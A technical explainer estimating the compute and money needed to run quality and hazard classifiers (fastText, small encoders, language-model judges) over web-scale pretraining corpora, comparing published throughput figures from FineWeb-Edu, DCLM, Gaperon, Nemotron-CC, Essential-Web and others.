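# What it costs to classify a web-scale training corpus, and what share of training compute hazard screening takes

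## What it takes to classify a training corpus, and how its cost is counted

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text called its pretraining corpus. For recent models, this corpus contains trillions of tokens, many of them from web pages. Some companies crawl the web themselves, and many other developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots begun in 2007. Raw web pages contain menus, advertisements, gibberish and many repeated passages, so developers discard much of the text before training.

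Simple rules, such as a list of blocked addresses, a minimum length or a cap on repeated lines, catch some unwanted text, and classifiers handle what the rules miss. A classifier is a program that scores documents. Its older use on web text is to select for quality. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024) used a classifier to extract an educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, from a larger web corpus, and *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) used one to build the DCLM-Baseline corpus. Developers also use classifiers for hazard screening, which removes text that could teach a model dangerous skills. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) screened out biology text relevant to weapons, on the hypothesis that attackers will find it harder to draw out knowledge that a model never acquired.

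The fraction of the training budget spent on classification matters more when a developer is deciding whether to run a hazard screen than when deciding whether to run a quality filter. The developer can expect a quality filter to make up for its cost by improving the model, but has to justify a hazard screen by the risk it removes.

### One document through the job

Suppose a crawler has stored a web page on keeping laboratory mice as HTML. The first step is to strip out the markup, menus and cookie notices, leaving running text. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of its pages, but Penedo et al. and Li et al. both extract the text again from the raw pages, which adds processor time before any classifier starts. Filtering rules and deduplication come next and may remove the page. In this example, the page survives and is 1,000 tokens long.

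The classifier gives the page a score, such as a 0.03 probability that it holds hazardous material. The program then compares the score with a threshold and keeps or drops the page. If a document is longer than the classifier's input window, the developer can cut it into chunks and score each one. O'Brien and colleagues flag a document when any chunk scores above the threshold. A developer who stores the scores can change the threshold later without running the classifier again.

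A filter's threshold can be a minimum score or a fixed fraction of documents, and the choice affects how much text the classifier has to process per token kept. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that score at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of what fraction of the web that is. DCLM-Baseline keeps the top 10% of documents, so its classifier processes ten documents for every one kept. Classification compute depends on the pool, meaning all the text the classifier runs over, while training compute depends on the text that is kept. A hazard screen usually drops far less than a strict quality filter. If it runs after that filter, its pool is close in size to the training set. If it runs before, it also has to process everything the quality filter would remove.

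### Three kinds of classifier

*Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) describes **fastText**, the classifier in common use that needs the least compute. It stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each word in a look-up table, plus vectors for short word sequences, which a hash function assigns to a fixed number of slots. To score the page on mice, fastText averages the vectors for its words and sequences, then multiplies the average by one small matrix of weights. Word order affects the score only within the short sequences.

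fastText does very little arithmetic. Suppose it uses a vector of 100 numbers for each word and another for each pair of neighbouring words. It then does about 200 additions per token, or about 200,000 for a 1,000-token page. It runs on ordinary processors and probably spends most of its time splitting the text into words and fetching vectors from memory, so the number of arithmetic operations is a poor guide to how much computing time it needs.

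**Small encoders** are transformers, the same family of neural network as large language models, but they output a score instead of text. Those used for this work have roughly 0.1 to 0.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The extra compute they use lets each layer mix information between tokens, so the word "culture" can affect the score differently in a laboratory protocol than in a travel blog.

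For every token it reads, an encoder uses each weight in its layers for one multiplication and one addition, so an encoder with n parameters does about 2n floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out this count for transformers in general. An encoder with 150 million parameters does 0.3 billion FLOPs per token and 300 billion for the page on mice, about 1.5 million times the fastText figure (arithmetic).

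The 2n rule is less accurate for small models than for large ones, and it can overstate or understate the compute. Kaplan and colleagues leave the embedding table, the list of starting vectors for the vocabulary, out of their parameter count because doing so gave them cleaner scaling laws. Looking up a vector in the table also takes almost no arithmetic, so counting its parameters overstates the compute. In a small encoder with 150 million parameters, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with vectors of 768 numbers takes 38 million, or a quarter of the total (arithmetic). The rule understates the compute for long inputs, because the attention step, in which tokens exchange information, takes more compute per token as the text grows. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, puts the ratio of attention FLOPs to all other FLOPs at T/8D for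 a typical design, where T is the length of the input in tokens and D is the width of the model. At a width of 768, attention adds a twelfth to the compute at 512 tokens and doubles it at 6,144 (arithmetic), unless the encoder restricts attention to nearby tokens. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) includes a similar correction for length, which shrinks as the model grows.

**Language-model judges.** A developer can also prompt a general language model to classify a document. Li and colleagues tried one such method, AskLLM, which asks a model whether a document is helpful. The compute is still 2n FLOPs per token, but n is far larger. A judge with 70 billion parameters uses 140 billion FLOPs per token, about 470 times the encoder's figure. It must also process the instructions again for each document (unless the software reuses that work) and generate an answer. With illustrative lengths of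 500 tokens for the instructions and 100 for the answer, the page on mice comes to 1,600 tokens and about 220 trillion FLOPs, roughly 750 times what the encoder needs.

A model also takes longer per FLOP to write tokens than to read them. It can read all the tokens of a document in parallel, but it writes its answer one token at a time and has to fetch its weights from memory for each step. Unless the software processes many documents at once, the processor spends most of the writing time waiting for data.

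Developers often reduce the cost by using the judge only on a sample. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model label a sample of pages, trained a small scoring layer on top of an existing encoder to reproduce those labels, and ran the encoder over the full corpus. Producing these labels, called teacher labels, is a one-off cost that doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, while applying the encoder is a running cost that grows with every token.

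### What training costs per token

Training a model of N parameters takes about 6N FLOPs per token, three times as many as running the same model on the token. The forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, takes 2N, as explained above. The backward pass computes how to adjust the weights, and it requires two matrix multiplications of the same size for each one in the forward pass. One computes the gradient for the layer's weights, which is used to adjust them. The other computes the gradient for the layer's inputs, which the preceding layer uses to compute its own gradients. The backward pass therefore takes 4N, which brings the total to 6N.

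Training a model of N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations. Classifying the pool requires only forward passes, which take 2n operations per token for an encoder of n parameters. If each document in a training set passes once through the encoder and once through training, the encoder's compute is 2n/(6N), or n/(3N), of the training compute (arithmetic).

Published figures vary slightly in how they apply the rule. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the two best-known studies of model scaling define N differently. Kaplan and colleagues exclude embeddings, while the later Chinchilla study counts every parameter. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, N means the active ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses six times the active parameters, counting the output layer but not the input embedding.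 Many training runs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass. If a run repeats the whole forward pass, the hardware performs about 8N FLOPs per token (arithmetic), although 6N would be enough without the recomputation. A share of training compute calculated against 8N is a quarter lower than one calculated against 6N.

### From FLOPs to hours and money

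FLOPs count the arithmetic in a job, regardless of which machine runs it. FLOP/s is a speed, though some papers write FLOPS for both. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor reserved for one hour, whether busy or idle. A CPU-hour is the same for one processor core. Wall-clock time is how long the job takes from start to finish. A job that needs 2,000 GPU-hours takes 20 hours on 100 GPUs and more than ten days on eight. The cost in money is the number of GPU-hours or CPU-hours multiplied by the hourly price.

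Getting from FLOPs to GPU-hours takes two facts about the hardware. The first is its peak speed. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists 312 trillion FLOP/s for Nvidia's A100 and 989.4 trillion for the H100, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* uses 2,250 trillion for the newer B300. The second is utilisation, the arithmetic a GPU performs divided by the most it could perform in the same time. In practice engineers measure tokens per second, multiply by the FLOPs each token requires, and divide by the peak, which is the definition in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026). Then:

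GPU-hours = FLOPs ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

The "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools display is a different quantity. It can stay high while the processor waits on memory and does little arithmetic.

Utilisation varies widely and tends to be low for small models. The planning table in *DataComp-LM* gives both FLOPs and H100-hours for the same training runs. Combined with the H100 peak above, these figures imply utilisation of about 43% for a model of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens, and about 22% for one of 412 million parameters. Software matters even more when a model generates output. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports 0.096% utilisation for an audio-language model run on one H100 with plain sequential code, and 9.95% for the same model and GPU with software that batches requests.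 The model's arithmetic per token was the same in both cases, so the slower set-up would need about a hundred times the GPU-hours for the same output.

An invented example shows how this affects a screening budget. A developer trains a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, after a 150-million-parameter encoder processes the same tokens. Each GPU has a peak speed of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s and rents for $2 an hour. Training reaches 40% utilisation, but the encoder reaches only 4% because short documents leave gaps in its batches and the processors that prepare the text can't keep up.

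| | FLOPs | GPU-hours | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 × 10²² | 20,800 | $41,700 |
| Screening | 3 × 10²⁰ | 2,080 | $4,170 |
| Screening ÷ training | 1% | 10% | 10% |

All the figures are calculated from invented inputs. The screen's share of training compute is small when counted in FLOPs and ten times larger when counted in GPU-hours. The difference comes entirely from the ratio of training utilisation to screening utilisation.

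The screen's share of training can also differ between GPU-hours and money. Suppose the developer moves the screen to older GPUs that peak at 300 trillion FLOP/s, reach 10% utilisation on this job and rent for $1 an hour. The screen now takes more GPU-hours than before (2,780) but costs less ($2,780). Its share of training is 13% in GPU-hours (of two different GPUs), 7% in money, and still 1% in FLOPs.

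### The screening share

The screening share is the cost of screening divided by the cost of training the model, both in the same unit. In the example, it can be 1%, 7%, 10% or 13% depending on the unit and hardware, so a percentage is hard to interpret without them.

Mixing units causes serious errors. Someone who knows only that the first version of the screen took 2,080 GPU-hours might multiply by the GPU's peak speed to get FLOPs, then divide by 6ND for the training run. The result, 25% (arithmetic), is wrong in any unit because it compares everything the GPUs could have computed during the screen with only the computation that training needed. The conversion is sound if it includes the screen's own utilisation, but few descriptions of a classification job report it.

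Regulators face the same problem when measuring training compute alone. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, lets developers estimate training compute from either GPU usage or the model's architecture, provided the estimate is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would barely change a screening share of 1%, but a tenfold difference in utilisation between the classifier and the model being trained would change it by a factor of about ten.

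FLOPs suit comparisons between studies that used different machines, while GPU-hours are closer to what a developer gives up by running the screen. Neither unit is a good measure of fastText or keyword matching, which mostly use CPU time and do little arithmetic. Adding CPU-hours to GPU-hours requires converting both to money, at prices that vary by year and provider.

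## Throughput of fastText and small encoder classifiers

Developers who publish the compute used in a classification run report it as GPU-hours for a number of tokens, GPU-hours for a number of documents, or wall-clock hours on a group of CPUs. Most of these figures convert to processor-hours per billion tokens or per million documents. For web text the two rates are close, because an average page has roughly 1,000 tokens. Li and colleagues extracted 240 trillion tokens from 200 billion web documents, which works out to 1,200 per document. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) describe a filtering pipeline that their company built. Their test sample from a 2025 crawl works out to an average of 982 tokens per document.

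### The encoder run behind FineWeb-Edu

In 2024, Penedo and colleagues ran an encoder over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb to score the educational value of each page. The run took 6,000 H100-hours, which works out to 0.4 H100-hours per billion tokens, or about 690,000 tokens per second on each GPU. They used the encoder Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, which turns a text into a single vector, and kept its weights fixed while training the scoring layer on top.

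Running the classifier after filtering and deduplication reduced the compute it needed. FineWeb had about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering, 20 trillion after deduplication and 15 trillion after some further rules, and the classifier ran only on those 15 trillion. By our calculation, classifying the 36 trillion at the same speed would have taken 14,400 H100-hours.

The figure of 690,000 tokens per second is nominal because it is the total number of tokens in the corpus divided by the GPU time, whether or not the encoder read them all. Many encoders have a maximum input length and ignore any text beyond it. Penedo and colleagues give no input length where they describe their classifier, so it is unclear whether it read whole pages or only their openings.

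The speed doesn't show whether the encoder read every token or stopped at 512 tokens per page, because both are believable for a small model. An encoder of 0.1 billion parameters, at the bottom of the usual range, needs 0.2 billion FLOPs per token. If it read every token at the nominal speed, each H100 performed about 139 trillion FLOP/s, or 14% of its peak (arithmetic). If it stopped at 512 tokens, and pages averaged 1,000 tokens, each H100 read at most 356,000 tokens per second and used at most 7% of its peak (arithmetic).

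### Two other encoder runs, fifteen times apart

For *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) built a family of French and English language models. They scored the web training text with XLM-R base, a multilingual encoder they fine-tuned to rate quality as low, medium or high. The encoder read at most 512 tokens of each document. Four machines, each with eight AMD MI250 GPUs, processed 20,000 documents per second, which works out to 625 per GPU.

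Classifying the English corpus of 6.5 billion documents took roughly 2,800 GPU-hours, which works out to 0.43 GPU-hours per million documents. This agrees with the stated speed of 20,000 documents per second on 32 GPUs, at which the corpus would take about 2,890 GPU-hours.

The French figures are less consistent than the English ones. Godey and colleagues report about 800 GPU-hours for 1 billion documents, but at the stated speed that job needs only about 440 (arithmetic). The document count may explain the discrepancy. They give 1 billion as the size of the French corpus after deduplication, but say the classifier ran on the corpus before deduplication. If so, it processed more than 1 billion documents, and 800 GPU-hours would have been enough for 1.8 billion (arithmetic). The English figure is safer to use.

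In *CCI3.0-HQ*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) filtered a Chinese web corpus with BGE-M3, an encoder of about 0.5 billion parameters, and again trained only a small scoring layer on top of it. Scoring about 1.5 billion samples took 9,700 A100-hours. That works out to 6.5 A100-hours per million documents, fifteen times the rate for Gaperon's English corpus.

Encoder size explains part of this difference. Even if XLM-R base had as few as 0.1 billion parameters, BGE-M3 would do five times as much arithmetic per token, so size accounts for at most a factor of five and leaves at least a factor of three unexplained.

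Longer inputs could account for all of it. If the Chinese samples averaged about 1,500 tokens and the encoder read them in full, it processed three times as many tokens per document as the 512-token limit allowed in the Gaperon run. But *CCI3.0-HQ* doesn't give an input length in its description of the classifier, so this is only a possibility.

The A100s may also have spent more of their time idle. Each scored about 43 samples per second. If those samples were 512 tokens long, the GPU performed about 22 trillion FLOP/s, or 7% of its peak (arithmetic), so a better set-up could run much faster. Godey and colleagues reduced the time their GPUs spent waiting by having several client programs send batches of documents to the GPU servers in parallel, and they used AMD's MIGraphX software to optimise the model for the hardware. The MI250 and the A100 also differ in peak speed and in how well standard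 software runs on them.

The published figures are not detailed enough to divide the remaining factor of three among these causes. An estimate based on parameter counts alone can be off by that much. Multiplying Gaperon's cost per document by five to account for the larger encoder gives about 3,200 GPU-hours for the Chinese corpus, a third of what it took (arithmetic).

### Hazards below the cut-off

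Gaperon's English corpus has about 4.7 trillion tokens in 6.5 billion documents. With a limit of 512 tokens per document, the encoder could process at most 3.3 trillion of them, so at least 29% of the corpus never reached the classifier. This percentage is calculated from the figures above and ignores differences between the two tokenisers.

Scoring only the first 512 tokens of a page is probably a reasonable way to save compute in a quality filter, because a page's quality tends to be consistent and spam is usually recognizable from the first line. Hazardous material is often much less evenly spread. A 3,000-token page on a laboratory's history might describe a dangerous procedure only in its last 500 tokens, and an encoder that stops at 512 would score the page without processing that description.

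The unread text all comes from documents longer than the input limit, which will include many scientific papers, theses and technical manuals. These documents are also the most likely to contain detailed procedures. A developer who uses an off-the-shelf quality classifier for hazard screening should therefore check its input limit before relying on its published speed.

Classifying the full text of every document takes more compute, though not by a large factor. If the Gaperon encoder scored every English document in chunks, as O'Brien and colleagues did, it would process at least 1.4 times as many tokens. If GPU time grows in proportion, the run would take at least 4,000 MI250-hours instead of 2,800 (calculated).

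The same correction may apply to FineWeb-Edu's 6,000 H100-hours. If its encoder processed whole pages, that figure already covers the full text. If it stopped at 512 tokens and pages averaged 1,000, processing the full text would take about 12,000 H100-hours or more (arithmetic).

### How DCLM applies fastText

Li and colleagues chose fastText over an encoder for DCLM-Baseline. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half positive examples and half negative. The positives came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from highly rated posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The negatives were random web pages that had passed the earlier filtering rules. The classifier learned to tell explanatory writing from ordinary web text without anyone having to grade individual pages.

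The classifier scored the documents that remained after rule-based filtering and deduplication. A developer who keeps a fixed percentage of them, as DCLM does, has to know how the scores are distributed before choosing a cut-off. In practice, the percentage becomes an ordinary score threshold. Gowtham and colleagues, who reuse the classifier, put DCLM's threshold at about 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1.

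The compute table in *DataComp-LM* covers training but not filtering. At the largest of the paper's five standard scales, a developer trains a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 276 billion tokens, which takes an estimated 7,300 H100-hours. The developer may select those tokens from a pool of 15.7 trillion, which works out to 57 pool tokens for every training token.

With a pool this large, the compute needed for classification depends heavily on where in the pipeline the classifier runs. An encoder running at the FineWeb-Edu rate would need about 6,300 H100-hours to score all 15.7 trillion tokens, or 86% of the training compute (arithmetic). But much of a raw crawl is in other languages, and simple rules can remove that text with little compute. In one crawl that Gowtham and colleagues processed, about a tenth of the tokens survived language identification and the filtering rules. If the same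 fraction survived here, the encoder would need about 630 H100-hours, or 9% of the training compute (arithmetic).

### Three classifiers at once in Nemotron-CC

Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, ran three classifiers over the same corpus. Two are linear layers on Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, the encoder that FineWeb-Edu uses, each trained on labels from a different language model. The third is DCLM's fastText classifier.

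They combined them because quality classifiers disagree about which pages are good. In one Common Crawl snapshot, the original FineWeb-Edu classifier and DCLM's classifier together selected 11.4 million documents as high quality, but both picked only 10.1% of these. FineWeb-Edu's alone picked 35.4%, and DCLM's alone picked 54.4%. (The final version of Nemotron-CC leaves out the original FineWeb-Edu classifier because of licence terms on its training labels.)

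To combine the scores, Su and colleagues sorted the documents by score into 20 equal groups for each of the three classifiers, then gave each document its highest group number. All three classifiers have to read every document. A fast classifier can't be used to filter out documents before the slower ones run, because a document with a low score from one classifier may still get the top score from another.

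Su and colleagues don't report how much compute these classifiers used, but a rough estimate is possible. The finished corpus contains 4.4 trillion tokens of original web text, and the classifiers must have processed at least that much. At the FineWeb-Edu rate, one encoder pass over it takes about 1,760 H100-hours (arithmetic). For comparison, training one of their 8-billion-parameter test models on 1 trillion tokens took about 40 hours on 1,024 H100s, or 41,000 H100-hours (arithmetic).

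One encoder pass per page might have been enough for both encoder classifiers. Su and colleagues kept the encoder frozen for both, so it produces the same vector for a given page. That vector can be computed once and passed to both linear layers, and the extra layer adds almost no compute. Su and colleagues don't specify whether they did this.

A developer who already runs a frozen encoder for quality filtering could store its vectors and later fit a hazard classifier to them without reading the corpus again. Storage would add to the cost, and the vectors might not separate a dangerous protocol from a harmless one.

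Some evidence exists on whether classifiers can share an encoder in this way, but it concerns quality and subject matter. Godey and colleagues tried to predict a document's quality and domain in a single pass, partly to save compute. They dropped the idea because the joint model predicted quality less well than one trained for quality alone, and its domain predictions were poor. But they were fine-tuning the shared encoder, so the two tasks could interfere with each other, which can't happen when the encoder is frozen. In *CCI3.0-HQ*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that unfreezing their encoder improved the results very little. Neither result shows how well frozen vectors would work for biology hazards.

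### How much cheaper fastText is

*Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares fastText with an encoder, which the paper calls an LLM-based classifier. Its table lists processing times for 15 trillion tokens of 1,000 hours for fastText and 6,000 hours for the encoder. At first glance, fastText needs a sixth of the compute.

The encoder's 6,000 hours are H100-hours, while fastText's 1,000 are wall-clock hours on a machine with 80 CPUs. The 6,000 figure matches the one for FineWeb-Edu's encoder, so it probably comes from that run rather than a new measurement. fastText's time works out to 80,000 CPU-hours, or 5.3 per billion tokens. Six H100s would finish the encoder's job in the same 1,000 hours that fastText took on 80 CPUs.

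Which method is cheaper then depends on rental prices. fastText is cheaper if an H100-hour costs more than 13.3 times as much as a CPU-hour. At invented prices of $2 per H100-hour and 5 cents per CPU-hour, the encoder costs $12,000 and fastText $4,000. This threefold difference is much smaller than one might expect from the amount of arithmetic each method requires.

Wang and colleagues' fastText classifier uses vectors of 256 numbers for single words, pairs and triples, which comes to about 768 additions per token. An encoder with 100 million parameters does about 260,000 times as many arithmetic operations per token. But each CPU running the fastText classifier processed only 52,000 tokens per second, or about 40 million of these additions. A modern processor core can do billions per second, so most of the time must have gone on other work.

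Some of that work is probably text preparation. Wang and colleagues convert English text to lower case, remove accents and extra spaces, and split the text with the tokeniser from DeepSeek-V2, a large language model, because it gave better results than splitting at spaces. They also ran their large experiments on Spark, which spreads a job across many machines and adds overhead. Their published time doesn't separate these steps from the classifier.

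Gowtham and colleagues measured a much faster fastText classifier in 2026. It scored 100 billion tokens in 30 minutes, while a BERT encoder with 110 million parameters took 1,290 minutes, 43 times as long. Running two fastText classifiers took 60 minutes. Each was a 1.7-gigabyte file. The researchers note that the running time depends on file size, which is consistent with memory access taking up much of fastText's time.

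The paper doesn't list the hardware for these times, but its other benchmarks used a cloud machine with 32 virtual CPUs. If fastText ran on the same machine, it needed 0.16 CPU-hours per billion tokens, a thirty-third of the Ultra-FineWeb figure (arithmetic). The encoder almost certainly used one or more GPUs, even if it read only half of the text. Reading every token in 1,290 minutes would have required 284 trillion FLOP/s, which is 91% of an A100's peak or 29% of an H100's (arithmetic). The ratio of 43 is then another comparison between hours on different machines.

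The table below shows how many times cheaper fastText would be than FineWeb-Edu's encoder for classifying 15 trillion tokens. All the entries are calculated, and the last column assumes that the fastText benchmark in *FLUX* used 32 virtual CPUs.

| Price of an H100-hour, in CPU-hours | fastText at the Ultra-FineWeb speed | fastText at the FLUX speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 times (encoder is cheaper) | 25 times |
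| 40 | 3 times | 100 times |
| 100 | 7.5 times | 250 times |

At the rate in *CCI3.0-HQ*, the encoder would take 97,000 A100-hours to classify 15 billion pages. Even the slower fastText set-up would need fewer CPU-hours than that, so fastText would be cheaper unless an A100 rented for less per hour than a CPU core (arithmetic).

A single ratio between fastText and encoders would be misleading, because fastText may cut the cost by a factor of about three with ordinary software and a hundred with well-optimised software. In both cases the total is small compared with the cost of training a large model on trillions of tokens, so a developer may reasonably care more about which classifier finds the right pages.

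FLUX also combines the two methods. Gowtham and colleagues used an encoder to compare about 1 million documents with benchmark questions, then trained fastText to recognise the kind of document that scored highly. Only fastText ran over the rest of the corpus. Even at the CCI3.0-HQ rate of 6.5 GPU-hours per million documents, the encoder step would take negligible compute.

### The filtering steps around the classifier

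Gowtham and colleagues also compared the filtering stages of DCLM, FineWeb and FLUX on 10,000 files from a 2025 crawl, using a machine with 32 virtual CPUs. DCLM's stages took 296 CPU-hours per terabyte of input, FineWeb's took 301, and FLUX's took 47. The researchers were testing their own product, so an independent measurement would be useful. But the gap is large, and they attribute it partly to a fast implementation in the Rust programming language.

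These figures cover only the filtering stage, according to the paper's appendix, although the introduction presents them as the efficiency of whole pipelines. In FLUX, this stage blocks certain web addresses, identifies language, applies rules about document quality and repetition, and removes unwanted lines. It runs after text extraction and before deduplication and the fastText quality classifier. Language identification also uses a fastText classifier, so the filtering stage does include one model that runs on nearly all of the text.

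CPU-hours per terabyte also don't account for how much input each pipeline has to filter. The same 10,000 files of web pages gave DCLM 1.20 terabytes to filter, FLUX 1.03 and FineWeb 0.60. Filtering took 356 CPU-hours for DCLM, 48.5 for FLUX and 181 for FineWeb. FineWeb's total is about half of DCLM's, even though the two use almost the same number of CPU-hours per terabyte.

Comparing these figures with the classifier runs requires an approximate conversion from terabytes to tokens. This works out to about 208 billion tokens per terabyte for FLUX's filtered English text and about 412 billion for its unfiltered multilingual input. At these ratios, filtering takes 0.7 to 1.5 CPU-hours per billion tokens for DCLM and FineWeb, and 0.1 to 0.2 for FLUX.

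Extracting text from HTML can take much more compute than filtering or classifying it. In a separate test on 10,000 files, Trafilatura, the extractor that FineWeb uses, took 47.3 hours, while Resiliparse, which DCLM uses, took 6.6 hours. Li and colleagues likewise found Resiliparse about eight times faster. If these are hours on the whole 32-CPU machine, Trafilatura needed about 1,500 CPU-hours to produce 35.5 billion tokens of English text, which works out to 43 CPU-hours per billion tokens. If one H100-hour is counted as 40 CPU-hours, FineWeb-Edu's encoder needs the equivalent of only 16 CPU-hours per billion tokens.

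### Published figures in common units

The rates below are calculated from the published totals. Figures marked with an asterisk assume 1,000 tokens per document, and those marked with a dagger assume a machine with 32 virtual CPUs. GPU-hours on different GPU models are not equivalent.

| Run | Processor | Published total | Hours per million documents | Hours per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
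| Penedo and colleagues, encoder for FineWeb-Edu, input length not given | H100 | 6,000 GPU-hours for 15 trillion tokens | 0.40* | 0.40 |
| Wang and colleagues, 0.5-billion-parameter encoder for CCI3.0-HQ | A100 | 9,700 GPU-hours for 1.5 billion documents | 6.5 | 6.5* |
| Godey and colleagues, XLM-R base on English text, first 512 tokens only | MI250 | 2,800 GPU-hours for 6.5 billion documents | 0.43 | 0.60 |
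| Wang and colleagues, fastText for Ultra-FineWeb | CPU | 80,000 CPU-hours for 15 trillion tokens | 5.3* | 5.3 |
| Gowtham and colleagues, one fastText classifier | Not stated | 30 minutes for 100 billion tokens | 0.16† | 0.16† |
| Gowtham and colleagues, 110-million-parameter BERT | Not stated | 1,290 minutes for 100 billion tokens | 0.21 machine-hours | 0.22 machine-hours |
| Gowtham and colleagues, filtering stages of DCLM and FineWeb | Virtual CPU | 296 and 301 CPU-hours per terabyte | 0.7–1.5* | 0.7–1.5 |
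| Gowtham and colleagues, filtering stage of FLUX | Virtual CPU | 47 CPU-hours per terabyte | 0.1–0.2* | 0.1–0.2 |

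## Cost of labels written by language models

"LLM-annotated" can mean that a large model labelled a sample of the dataset, which developers then used to train a cheaper classifier, or that a language model read every document. The cost of the language model's labels depends heavily on which method was used, since the sample for FineWeb-Edu was only about one page in 33,000 (arithmetic).

### Labelling a sample

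Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 pages before they trained the FineWeb-Edu classifier. If each page has 1,000 tokens, the instructions 500 and the answer 100, as in the example of the page on mice, the model processed about 740 million tokens, which takes 1.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs at 140 billion FLOPs per token. If the classifier had 0.1 billion parameters, its pass over 15 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs if it read everything, or half that if it stopped at 512 tokens per page. The labels therefore needed 3% to 7% as much arithmetic as the classifier's pass (all calculated).

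Generating the labels takes about 70 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or 290 at 10%, compared with 6,000 for the encoder. Even if the assumed lengths are off by a factor of two, the labels would still take far less compute than the encoder. Running the 70-billion-parameter model over all 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 2.4 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, roughly 390 times as many as the encoder (calculated).

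Teacher labels can cost more than this. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 24 trillion tokens that Essential AI built from Common Crawl. Each of its 23.6 billion documents has labels in 12 categories, such as subject, type of page and depth of reasoning. The teacher, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, labelled 104.6 million documents, about 230 times as many as the teacher labelled for FineWeb-Edu. It processed each one twice because the researchers added categories partway through.

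The teacher processed 1.40 documents per second on each GPU with the prompt from the first of those passes. At that speed, the first pass works out to about 20,800 GPU-hours, probably on AMD's MI300X, which the company used for the rest of the corpus. The small model trained on these labels later took about 90,000 MI300X-hours to process the whole corpus. The teacher therefore added at least 23% to the compute for the corpus-wide run, compared with 1% to 5% for FineWeb-Edu.

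Much of that labelling was probably unnecessary for training the small model. Hojel and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 82 billion tokens of labelled documents, then found that versions trained on 12, 22 and 42 billion tokens agreed with the reference labels equally well. A document and its answer average 985 tokens, so 12 billion tokens is about 12 million documents. Labelling only those documents would have taken about 2,400 GPU-hours for the first pass (arithmetic). The researchers also used the full set to test how well the categories recover known mathematics and programming pages.

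Fine-tuning took much less compute than labelling. By the 6ND rule, training 0.5 billion parameters on 82 billion tokens takes 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about 1% of the FLOPs in the corpus-wide run. At 22% utilisation, which Li and colleagues' planning table implies for a model of similar size, this would take about 310 H100-hours. The shorter run on 12 billion tokens would take 46. All the fine-tuning runs in the paper, including trial runs and the final one, used roughly 350 billion tokens in total and took 5% of the FLOPs in the corpus-wide run (arithmetic).

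A developer of a hazard classifier may have more trouble getting labels than paying for them. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained a family of small annotation models on labels from several commercial and open models. The commercial services' content filters sometimes blocked problematic documents, so the researchers labelled a small number by hand. These documents are a fringe case for a general-purpose annotator, but a hazard classifier needs them as positive examples, so its developer may have to label them with an open model or pay experts to read them.

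### Running a small language model over the whole pool

Essential AI's labeling run took 90,000 MI300X-hours, or 3.8 per million documents and 3.75 per billion tokens. This total is better supported than most because two other estimates come close to it. The company ran 512 GPUs for about a week, which gives 86,000 GPU-hours, and the model's measured speed of 70.28 documents per second gives 93,000. Per token, the run took about nine times as many GPU-hours as FineWeb-Edu's encoder, though on a different GPU.

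Hojel and colleagues also measured how speed depends on model size, the instructions and answer length. The original instructions are 2,104 tokens long, and the average document is 934.

| Model | Instructions | Average answer | Documents per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | Original | 791 tokens | 1.40 |
| 32 billion parameters | None | 51 tokens | 6.30 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Original | 791 tokens | 5.07 |
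| 0.5 billion parameters | None | 791 tokens | 5.46 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Original | 51 tokens | 50.91 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | None | 51 tokens | 70.28 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | None | Scores only, no text | 189.23 |

Switching to a model 64 times smaller made the job only 3.6 times faster when the instructions and answers stayed the same. Cutting the answer from 791 tokens to 51 then made the job another ten times faster. The software processed the instructions once and reused the result for every document. Excluding those instructions, the shorter answer reduced the number of tokens to process by a calculated factor of only 1.75. The rest of the speedup came from doing less of the slow, token-by-token writing.

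At these speeds, the small model takes 5.3 milliseconds of GPU time per document when it outputs only scores, or about 5.7 microseconds per token it reads. Writing the 51-token answer adds 8.9 milliseconds, or about 175 microseconds per token. Writing a token therefore takes roughly 30 times as long as reading one on this model and GPU (arithmetic).

Removing the instructions made the small model another 1.4 times faster, even though the software already reused its computation on them. The model doesn't need the instructions because fine-tuning taught it the categories and the answer format. This version showed little or no loss of agreement compared with one that kept the long prompt and long answers.

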